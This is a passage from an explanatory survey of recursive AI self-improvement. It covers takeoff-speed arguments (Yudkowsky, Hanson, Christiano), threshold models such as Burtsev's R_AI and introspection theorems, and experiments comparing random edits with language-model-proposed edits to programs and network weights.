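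Evolution also struggles with designs that are useless until they are complete. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but they are extremely rare in living things because a partly formed wheel is useless. An engineer can work out the whole design before building it. In the earlier example of four changes that help only in combination, the engineer proposes all four at once, while a blind search needs 100 million trials.

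Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. When it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. An AI, by contrast, could test a change and immediately use it in its next search.

These are good reasons to expect directed changes to beat random ones. They don't show that *m* will jump past 1, which also depends on how many insights AI design needs and how much each contributes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that evolution has occasionally found something similar to an insight. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, made a huge range of later adaptations easier to evolve.

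### Chalmers's and Bostrom's conditions

Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each AI can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original and the fiftieth about 117 times. But the ability to build a better successor is not enough for takeoff, because the gains may shrink with each generation. If the first successor is 10% more intelligent than the original, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

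In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the effort. If its effort is then proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year, so crossover doesn't guarantee acceleration.

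### The gradualist reply

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall doubts that an AI system could sustain self-improvement on its own. In *Engineering Utopia* (2008), he argues that many stories of overnight takeoff are circular, because the AI needs superhuman abilities at the start to make the improvements that are supposed to give it those abilities. Yampolskiy calls this kind of objection a "Catch 22". Because AI progress depends on a community that supplies chips, tools and ideas, Hall thinks a young AI would do better to specialise in what it does best and buy everything else.

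An AI can be copied, so one that does the work of a single researcher might soon do the work of thousands. Whether it could match a research community would then depend partly on the price of computing power. Yudkowsky adds that human research is inefficient, because few people work on any one problem and those who do often duplicate each other's work.

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. Hanson argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements from many firms, which copy, buy and build on each other's work. A firm with a slightly better AI would therefore gain only a small lead, and its competitors would soon catch up. Hanson still expects very fast growth, but across the whole world economy together, and has predicted that AI could cut the economy's doubling time to between a month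 and a year.

Yudkowsky agrees that sharing affects how far one group can get ahead of others. Countries stay fairly close to one another because knowledge crosses borders, while human ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because the two lines didn't exchange genes. He expected AI projects to be more like the human and chimpanzee lines because he thought their designs were too different to share improvements. But open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing code, which made him take Hanson's view more seriously.

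Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that someone will probably build an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before anyone builds one that is great at it. Many developers want such a system, and even a mediocre one is useful. It would speed up research somewhat, and its successor would speed up research more. By the time a great self-improver arrived, the rest of the world would also be advancing faster, so the new system would have less of an advantage. Christiano predicts a full four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Yudkowsky does not expect growth figures to show this earlier acceleration.

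Christiano also responds to the example of human evolution. He argues that chimpanzees weren't being selected for skill with technology, so a few changes could have a dramatic effect once selection happened to favour the relevant abilities. AI developers constantly work on useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such large gains.

Both sides can accept a threshold at *m* = 1, but they disagree about whether a small advance in AI can cause a large jump in *m* within a single project. If *m* rises gradually through 0.5 and 0.9, the total gain from each human improvement grows from twice the improvement's own value to ten times, and people can see the acceleration coming. If one insight raises a project's *m* from 0.2 to 2, the total gain before the jump is only 1.25 times the improvement's own value, so people get little warning. Current AI systems speed up AI research while people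 still do much of the work, which fits a gradual rise, although a later jump remains possible.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a condition for the compounding threshold. The model covers a whole development process, including people, computers and tests. Let *x* be the AI's capability at research, measured by the logarithm of how far it has reduced the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. The speed of progress is

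speed = *b* × *f*(*x*) × *e*^Φ

Here *b* is the baseline productivity of research, *f*(*x*) falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find, and *e*^Φ is the boost from using AI in research. An increase in *x* affects the speed in two opposite ways, which Burtsev describes with three quantities:

- **σ, frontier hardness**, is the rate at which progress gets harder as capability rises. When *x* rises by 0.01, *f*(*x*) falls by about σ percent.
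- ***a*, recursive gain**, is the rate at which better AI could raise research productivity. When *x* rises by 0.01, productivity could rise by about *a* percent.
- **χ, operational closure**, is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.

Ignoring delays, a rise of 0.01 in *x* therefore changes the speed of progress by about χ*a* − σ percent. Progress speeds up if χ*a* is greater than σ, which is the same as saying that

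R_AI = χ*a*/σ

is greater than 1. Suppose *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. Better AI adds 1.5% to the speed of research and greater difficulty takes away 2%, so progress slows by 0.5% and R_AI is 0.75. If the laboratory improves its testing so that χ rises to 0.8, AI adds 2.4%. Progress now speeds up by 0.4%, and R_AI is 1.2.

The AI has the same capability in both cases, so there is no single level of capability at which R_AI passes 1. A laboratory with a weaker AI could be above the threshold while one with a stronger AI is below it, if the first laboratory uses its AI better or has easier improvements left to find.

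### Fast progress and the threshold

Suppose two laboratories are identical except that one has a slightly more capable AI. The leader faces harder problems, which shrink its lead at a rate of *v*σ, where *v* is the speed of progress, but its better AI adds to the lead at a rate of *v*χ*a*. Each unit of lead therefore produces χ*a*/σ units of new lead over its lifetime, which does not depend on *v*.

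A laboratory that doubles its baseline productivity by hiring more people may therefore progress twice as fast with no change in R_AI, so fast progress alone does not show that it has crossed the threshold. Extra computing power could change R_AI indirectly, for example by letting the laboratory test more of the AI's ideas, which would raise χ.

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast progress. An improvement takes time τ to reach the next system, so however fast research becomes, the growth rate of the lead can't exceed ln(R_AI)/τ. If τ is half a year and R_AI is 1.06, the lead takes at least about six years to double. At first, a laboratory just past the threshold would therefore look much like one just below it.

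Burtsev illustrates this with a scale, *x*, on which today's AI is at 0 and the limit of current research methods is at 1. Hardness is 2/(1 − *x*), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway and 20 at 0.9. Operational closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1. With *a* = 3, R_AI starts at 0.75, passes 1 at about *x* = 0.11, and peaks at about 1.06. It falls below 1 again at about *x* = 0.30, because the remaining improvements are too hard to find.

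The table shows how the results vary with *a*. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The delay is half a year.

| Recursive gain, *a* | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
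| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys and picked the values of *a* to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts. The second row does show that feedback can have a large effect without crossing the threshold. In that row, feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years even though R_AI never exceeds 0.18.

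In this model, the self-reinforcing phase has to end because difficulty grows without bound as *x* approaches its limit of 1, while the benefit of better AI stays bounded. A new research method could raise that limit. With *a* = 3, R_AI is about 0.75 halfway along the original scale. If a discovery raised the limit from 1 to 1.5 at that point, difficulty would halve and R_AI would rise to about 1.5, starting a second self-reinforcing phase.

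Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none crosses it alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory has an R_AI of 0.7, but the two together have 1.1. Hall and Hanson could therefore be right that no system or firm takes off by itself, and the research community as a whole could still have a threshold.

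### The economic version of the condition

Cunningham and colleagues reach a closely related condition using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable AI system. Past improvements in efficiency can make further ones easier or harder to find. More efficient training also produces more capable AI, which then helps with research.

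Suppose the first effect has an elasticity of 0.4. For the second effect, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.8%. Multiplying these gives the second effect an elasticity of 0.4, so the total is 0.8. Efficiency keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If a 1% gain in capability raised research output by 1.4% instead, the second effect would be 0.7 and the total 1.1. Efficiency would then improve by a larger percentage each year, even with a fixed number of researchers and computers.

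The two conditions are the same if both models measure progress on the same logarithmic scale and there is no delay. Burtsev's σ corresponds to 1 minus the first effect, and χ*a* corresponds to the second effect. In the example, R_AI is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 in the first case and 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 in the second case.

Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* suggests a thought experiment for judging how strong this kind of feedback is. If Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, how much more slowly would they improve their chips? A small slowdown would mean that better computers contribute little to designing the next generation of chips, even though every engineer uses them.

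Cunningham and colleagues also show how acceleration can stop when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second stage no longer needs any computing power, the total falls only by half. Progress speeds up in a temporary "growth spurt", which ends unless AI learns to improve the first stage too. A shortage of data, computing power or human judgement could have a similar effect.

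Estimates disagree on whether current AI development is above the threshold. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts it below, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives central estimates above, with ranges that span the threshold.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a threshold that, like von Neumann's, depends on how a system is organised. They conjecture that an AI can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can introspect, meaning that it can simulate its own program and use the results to choose changes.

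Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure that transforms programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. They apply this to a procedure that simulates a program for a limited time, scores the result and edits the code. The theorem guarantees that some program does all of this to itself, but it doesn't show that any existing language model works this way.

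A program of this type can provably turn itself into any other program eventually. In the proof, it counts through every possible string of code, accepting each change without evaluating it, until it reaches the target program. If the target is 100 bits long, the program must first go through about 10³⁰ shorter strings. The result covers which programs the system can reach, but not whether it would find an improvement within a realistic budget.

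A second theorem, which comes closer to describing a threshold, covers systems that can make any specified edit to any part of themselves and keep this ability. To produce an edited copy of its whole program, a system must be able to produce the program itself. A finite program can't contain a complete literal copy of itself plus anything else, so it must store a description and a way to expand it, much like von Neumann's tape and constructor.

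This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system receives none of its own code from outside. An agent that reads its source code from a file violates this assumption but can still find improvements. The second is that the system computes its own changes, which excludes random mutation. Zhang and colleagues place random mutation below the threshold, yet in their own account of von Neumann's machine, random errors and selection produce more sophisticated machines.

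The theorem also requires much more than improvement does, since a system can get better by editing its instructions or a small part of its code, without being able to rewrite everything. And the proof shows only that the system needs a description of itself, whereas the conjecture requires that the system has to simulate itself.

Zhang and colleagues find only partial introspection in current language models. In one experiment they review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Other experiments showed no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the ability to self-improve would rise suddenly or gradually as introspection became more accurate.

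## Experiments on changing program code

Computer programs are convenient for measuring hit rates, because a computer can often run and score a changed program within seconds. In most of these experiments, the program being changed is separate from the system that proposes the changes. That system therefore stays the same throughout, and researchers can compare its edits with random edits to the same code.

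### AM and EURISKO

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to try next. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in one hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

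AM stored its concepts as short functions in the programming language Lisp and made new ones by editing that code, for example by replacing one function with another or removing one of a function's inputs. The edits used no knowledge of mathematics, yet Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), credited them with a high "hit rate" of useful new concepts. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced this success to the language. Because Lisp has mathematical roots, many short Lisp programs express meaningful mathematics, and a small change to such a program tends to produce another meaningful one. In terms of *p* = *r* × *k*, Lisp gave AM an unusually large *r*, the share of random changes that help.

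AM eventually ran out of discoveries because it couldn't devise new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, also searched for heuristics. The same kinds of edit almost always produced useless rules when he applied them to heuristics written in Lisp. He then designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of small entries, such as the conditions for using it and the actions it recommends. Simple edits in that language usually produced a meaningful variant. Lenat had raised *r* by changing how the heuristics were written, even though the edits were still blind. EURISKO could also edit its own control code, but this always caused bugs.

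EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Its fleet won the American championship in 1981. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the program changed its ships at random at first and later used patterns in the results to choose its changes.

Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, thinks that the explanation based on Lisp is correct but incomplete. Multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting concepts, and the function that lists a number's divisors was five edits away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. In Haase's view, AM found them sooner because it recognised useful concepts along the way and built on them. AM's heuristics gave credit for partial progress, so the search didn't have to find all five edits at once. Separating the heuristics'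 contribution from Lisp's would require testing a version of AM without the heuristics.

### Random edits to ordinary software

Lenat's edits worked on short functions in a language that suited them. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) tested random edits to ordinary software by deleting, copying and swapping randomly chosen pieces of code in 22 programs, with more than 150,000 lines in total. On average, 36.8% of the edits left a program that still passed all its tests. Even for the most fragile program, the figure was 21.2%.

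These percentages measure viability, the share of changes that leave a working system. The hit rate can't exceed viability, since a broken program is no improvement, but it can be far lower. Many harmless edits achieve nothing. For example, one common sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part separately, and changing which part is sorted first doesn't affect the result. Other edits do damage that no test detects, although Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relation between viability and how much of the program the tests covered.

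Some harmless edits are useful. Schulte and colleagues planted a bug in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed its tests, leaving out the test that would reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug. If each variant was one edit away from the original, producing 5,000 took about 13,600 edits at the average viability. Random edits would then have fixed each of these eight bugs at a rate of very roughly one in 14,000 or better. At one second per test run, 14,000 trials take about four hours.

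Harmless edits can also make coordinated changes easier to find. If the first half of a two-part improvement does no damage, a search can keep it until it finds the second half. A loop that keeps only changes that raise the score loses this advantage.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an evolutionary search for programs that learn from data, a task closer to AI development. The search started from empty programs, modified them at random and periodically selected the best performers. It discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors. On some tasks it could start from an existing algorithm and adapt it. When a task called for fast training, for example, it found learning-rate decay, which makes the adjustments smaller as training goes on.

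Very few of the programs this search could reach are working algorithms. The search probably succeeded because its score rewarded partial progress. A program that predicted slightly better than chance beat an empty one, so evolution could build a learning algorithm in stages. The tasks were also small, such as telling two kinds of object apart in tiny images. Researchers already knew about gradient descent and learning-rate decay, so these results show that random edits can reach important ideas in machine learning, but not that such a search could improve on the best current methods.

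### Language models as a source of edits

Genetic programming, the standard way to evolve programs, relies on random edits. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues compared random edits with edits from a small language model with 300 million weights. The model had learned from changes that programmers made to code on GitHub and their short descriptions of those changes.

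The main comparison used the function 4-Parity, which adds four bits (zeros and ones) and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Lehman and colleagues introduced up to five bugs. The first four each misnamed one of the four variables, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two when it computed the remainder. Each method then had to fix all the bugs in a single edit.

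The success rate of random edits fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of 100,000 random edits fixed all five bugs. The language model could fix all five, and its success rate hardly changed over the first four bugs, dropping only with the fifth, which was of a different kind.

This is expected when changes must be coordinated, because each extra change multiplies the number of random trials needed. Correcting the bugs one at a time would not help much in the Python version of the function, because the program crashes if even one variable is misnamed, so a test shows no progress until every name is right. For the language model, the four misnamed variables were close to a single problem, because it could correct them all together once it had the pattern. The difficulty seems to have depended more on how many different ideas the repair needed than on how many places in the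 code had to change.

The comparison favoured the model in some ways. Lehman and colleagues gave it the instruction "Fixed bugs.", and it could read a comment in the code that explained what the function was for, neither of which random edits can use. Parity is also a textbook exercise, so the model may have seen correct versions in training. But Lehman and colleagues tuned the rate of random edits by hand and restricted them to the type of change that could fix these bugs. A second test used a quadratic formula with up to two wrong signs, where the function's description left more doubt about the correct form. Adding a second wrong sign sharply reduced the success of random edits but had no effect on the model's.

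Lehman and colleagues also used the model to search for programs that design walking robots in a simple simulated world. The model's training data contained no such programs. Starting from a few barely functional handwritten designs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working robots, with about a million trials in each run. Selection made this possible, since the model alone had no information about which designs would walk.

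After a first series of runs, Lehman and colleagues trained the model further on the edits that the search had accepted. A larger share of its edits then ran without errors, and the search found better and more varied robots. The training had raised *k*, the factor by which the model's proposals beat random ones. In preliminary experiments, further rounds of training brought diminishing returns.

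### Speeding up Java software

A language model's advantage is much smaller when a single simple edit can help. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) tried to speed up JCodec, a Java program. They compared edits by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of random edit. The random edits were either statement edits, which copied, deleted, replaced or swapped existing lines, or insertions, which added commands that leave a loop or function early or skip part of it.

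In the first experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 edits of each kind and counted how many passed all the tests. In the second, they ran a step-by-step search with 990 trials for each kind to look for faster versions.

| Kind of edit | Passed all tests | Distinct edits that passed | Speed-ups found in the search | Largest speed-up (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random statement edits | 91 | 80 | 71 | 508 |
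| Random insertions | 166 | 161 | 136 | 313 |
| Model, medium prompt | 292 | 154 | 164 | 395 |
| Model, detailed prompt | 230 | 110 | 196 | 316 |

The model's edits passed the tests more often, but many were duplicates. With the medium prompt, only 154 of the 292 passing edits were distinct, slightly fewer than the 161 distinct random insertions. About a third of the model's replies to that prompt reproduced the original code.

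In the search, the share of edits that sped up the program ranged from 7% for random statement edits to 20% for the model with the detailed prompt, which included an example of an edit that had worked before. The model was between 1.2 and 2.8 times as likely as random edits to find a speed-up. However, the largest speed-up came from a random statement edit, and successful statement edits typically produced larger speed-ups than the model's successful edits.

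The contrast with 4-Parity suggests that a language model helps more when more changes must be right at once. A random edit can make a program faster by removing one of possibly many unnecessary steps, but it has almost no chance of making five matching corrections. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the model and the programming language, so the comparison is only suggestive.

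The model's results also depended on the prompt. With a third prompt, which asked only for code and gave no other information, none of its 1,000 edits passed, mostly because the software could not read its replies. Some of the speed-ups may not have been real improvements, because an insertion that exits a function early might make a program faster by skipping work that the tests don't check.

### Loss of variety

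The expected number of trials is 1/*p* only if the trials are independent. A model that keeps proposing the same edit gets no benefit from extra trials. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this repetition by having models edit a program 300 times in a row and accepting every valid edit, whether or not it helped. The programs were written in a small language for controlling an agent on a grid.

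Random edits produced about 270 different programs in 300 steps. With the model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 different prompts, 71% of the runs produced fewer than 100. The loss of variety was greater in the programs' structure, meaning the arrangement of loops and conditions without the details. Random edits produced about 143 different structures, while a typical run with the model produced about 10. Many runs ended up alternating between the same two programs.

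The wording of the prompt greatly affected how varied the programs were. When asked to generate a program "that includes exploratory modifications", the model produced an average of 269 programs and 140 structures, about as many as random edits did. When asked for "a small mutation", it produced 52 programs and fewer than two structures. Prompts with similar meanings often had very different effects, so it was hard to predict which ones would keep the search varied.

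The variety of programs also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in 300 steps, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, counting the starting program. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning, and both produced more variety with it. They ran each model only once per prompt, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

These runs had no selection, and a search that discards poor versions and returns to good ones might escape the repetition. Many search systems also preserve variety deliberately. Lehman and colleagues, for example, sorted their robots by height, width and mass and kept the best one in each category. Even so, the number of trials can overstate how much a model has explored. If 300 edits yield only 52 different programs, there are at most 52 chances to find an improvement.

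### Which models search well

Varied proposals are useful only if some of them are good. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks. Four of the tasks involved code. Two of these were to find an equation that fits data, and two were to find a rule for packing items into bins. The other tasks involved finding short routes between cities and improving the instructions given to another model. Each search ran for 30 rounds, and on each task every model started from the same set of solutions.

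Zhang and colleagues also measured each model's unaided ability, which was its best result from 12 attempts at the task without any search. The table gives average scores across all the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, for seven of the models.

| Model | Unaided | After the first round of search | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 46.5 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 56.9 | 75.3 |
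| Mistral 24B | 42.8 | 51.0 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 45.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.6 | 47.2 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 47.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 45.8 | 59.3 |

Models that did better unaided generally finished higher, but there were clear exceptions. Mistral 24B had the best final score of the 15 models, although six others had done better than it unaided. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first round and then fell behind.

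These results show no sign of a capability threshold below which the search fails completely. Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, still raised its score from 47 to 63. On the equation tasks it scored zero unaided, but when the search gave it working equations to improve, its score rose from 69 after the first round to 81 after the last. Gemma 3n 4B, another small model, also scored zero unaided and gained only about one point from the search. Some weak models, though not all, can therefore improve an existing solution to a problem they can't solve themselves.

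The best predictor of a model's final score was how often it improved on the best solution so far. This rate explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as unaided ability did. This is partly expected, because a search that finds more improvements tends to end with a better solution. A more informative measure was how often a model's proposal beat the solutions it had been given to work from. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for this, unaided ability no longer had a statistically clear effect.

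They also tested the idea by mixing models. For three tasks, they chose pairs of models with similar unaided ability but different skill at making small improvements. As the worse improver wrote a larger share of the proposals, results on route-finding and bin packing got steadily worse. The effect on instructions was weaker and less consistent. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because replacing one model with another changes more than skill at small improvements.

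Models that made larger changes also tended to get worse final results, apparently because larger changes were less likely to improve on the starting solution. Fisher's geometric model likewise predicts that larger steps are less likely to succeed. Novelty did not predict success on its own. It made improvements more likely only when the search stayed close to solutions that already worked, which may be why random edits, though highly varied, are often of little use.

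These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, and a stronger model might make large changes reliably. The result still matters for any threshold based on capability, because a model's general ability is only a rough guide to *k*. Two models with the same test scores could be on opposite sides of the budget threshold.

### Cheap models first, strong models later

If early improvements are easy to find, a weaker model may be good enough to find them. In *Relay, Don't Route*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap model, Qwen-3.5-Flash, with a stronger one from the same family, Qwen-3.5-Plus. They ran each model ten times on each of three programming tasks, for 100 rounds per run.

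Over the first 20 rounds, the cheap model gained 0.82, 1.01 and 0.83 times as much as the strong one on the three tasks. The strong model cost four to six times as much for the same amount of text. If both models used similar amounts of text, the cheap one made roughly three to six times as much early progress per dollar.

Both models made most of their progress early. The first 20 rounds accounted for 76% of the cheap model's total improvement and 79% of the strong model's. A typical run improved on its best solution only seven times in 100 rounds, which Luo and colleagues describe as a few distinct jumps. This description of a typical run need not conflict with the finding that good models make frequent small improvements, which comes from comparing more successful runs with less successful ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that improvements became rarer as the search went on.

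Luo and colleagues then built a system that starts with the cheap model and passes its best and most varied programs to the strong model once progress slows. They compared it with searches that used only one of the models on four tasks. The table gives average scores over three runs at the largest budget, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Cheap model only | Strong model only | Cheap, then strong |
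|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square | 2.32 | 2.45 | 2.54 |
| Packing circles in a rectangle | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| Scheduling transactions | 3,874 | 3,722 | 3,943 |
| Prism (a computer-systems task) | 26.24 | 26.10 | 26.25 |

The cheap model beat the strong one on two of the tasks at less than half the cost, but the differences in score were small compared with the variation between runs. On packing circles in a square, handing over from the cheap model to the strong one had a clearer advantage over using either model alone. Reversing the order made the result on that task much worse.

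This fits the two opposed effects of capability, since a modest *k* is enough while easy improvements remain and a higher *k* becomes worthwhile once they run out. On the circle-packing task, reserving 85% of the budget for the strong model gave the best results, so the cheap model was most useful as a short first stage. Both models are fairly capable, so the experiment doesn't show how a much weaker one would do in the first stage.

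### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same loop of proposing, testing and selecting to larger programs. It uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini, the family of models that generates its proposals, by 23%. This shortened Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

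Most later systems are designed to reach such results with fewer trials or cheaper models. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, found a record packing of 26 circles in a square with only about 150 trials. It rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, which counters the loss of variety.

The evidence on weaker models is mixed. In Google DeepMind's own tests, AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model. LEVI, a 2026 system that gives different kinds of edit to different models, is based on the idea that a better search method can make up for a smaller model. In tests by Luo and colleagues, however, LEVI scored lower on all four tasks than a simple search that used only the strong model, even at the largest budget. Their own handover system scored higher than the simple search on all four. A good search method can therefore make up for some use of a weaker model,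 but the benefit depends on when the search uses that model.

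## Experiments on random changes to a network's weights

Adding a little random noise to the weights of a trained language model often leaves it working and sometimes raises its score on a task, even though setting billions of weights at random would practically never produce a working model. Both outcomes are more common in larger models, at least up to a point. Ordinary software seems to behave differently. Random edits seldom improve it, and nothing suggests that they help more often when the software is better.

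### Solution density

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random changes to a trained model help. They define the solution density δ(*m*) as the probability that a random change raises the model's score by at least *m*:

δ(*m*) = P[*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*]

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, and *s* is its score on some task. The change, ε, is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Solution density is the fraction of these random changes that improve the score by at least *m*, which is the success rate of an undirected search.

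Gan and Isola applied such changes to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 500 random changes to each model, with σ set to 0.005 throughout. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, for example making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. The share of changes that left the score equal or higher rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

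These percentages are for a margin of zero, so they don't show that most random changes improve a model. If a change is as likely to turn a right answer wrong as a wrong answer right, the score will stay level or rise at least half the time by chance. The increase from 0% to about 60% could therefore mainly mean that large models withstand noise that ruins small ones, which is a gain in viability.

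Gan and Isola also found that density rose with size when they required a gain of five points. A gain that large is better evidence of improvement, because on a test as long as GSM8K (1,319 questions), randomly reshuffling the answers to a tenth of the questions would typically move the score by less than one point.

The density also depends on σ. As in Fisher's model, smaller changes are more likely to help. Gan and Isola improved the smallest model with such changes, so a density of 0% at σ = 0.005 doesn't mean that a small model has no better versions nearby.

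### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned random guessing into a training method, RandOpt, which has three steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the model and add different random noise to each, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions and keep the best *K*.
3. Give each new question to all *K* copies and return the most common answer.

In the main experiments, *N* was 5,000 and *K* was 50. The search requires generating a million answers, but the copies don't depend on one another, so they can all run at the same time. On a cluster of 200 processors, a search with 2,000 copies of a model with 7 billion weights took 3.2 minutes.

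The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after RandOpt.

| Model (billions of weights) | Countdown, before | Countdown, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 8.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.7 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-3 (7) | 64.8 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 10.8 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

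With equal computation for training, RandOpt mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning, the standard method for this kind of task. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The comparison favors RandOpt, because it used 50 answers to each question while the models trained by reinforcement learning gave one. On Countdown, OLMo-3 models trained by two kinds of reinforcement learning scored about 79% when each used 50 votes.

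### Dependence on the starting model

Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on Countdown with starting models of many sizes. It scored close to zero with untrained networks of every size. It did not improve GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 0.1 billion weights, and it improved the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model only slightly. The gains rose rapidly from about 1.5 billion weights, then shrank in the largest models, which already solved more of the problems without RandOpt.

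This looks like a budget threshold, but where it falls depends on the task. The smallest Qwen model gained only 8 points on Countdown, where it started near zero, and 14 points on GSM8K, where it could already solve 40% of the problems. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 48 points on Countdown and only 7 on GSM8K. These results show both effects of starting capability, since a better model has more useful versions nearby but less left to gain.

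Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a toy experiment with a network that predicts how a curve continues. They prepared the network in three ways, made 1,000 random changes to each version, and looked for changes that made it continue a straight line correctly.

- **Needle in a haystack.** Without any training, small changes had almost no visible effect, and none of the changed networks continued the line well.
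- **Thicket.** After training on waves, lines, sawtooth curves and other shapes, the changed networks continued the curve in many different ways. Some of them drew the straight line.
- **Plateau.** After training on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so no change could help much.

The difference between the last two networks is the variety of their training. This suggests that varied training could matter as much as size in language models, although Gan and Isola leave open why large models enter the thicket regime.

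### One model or a vote of fifty

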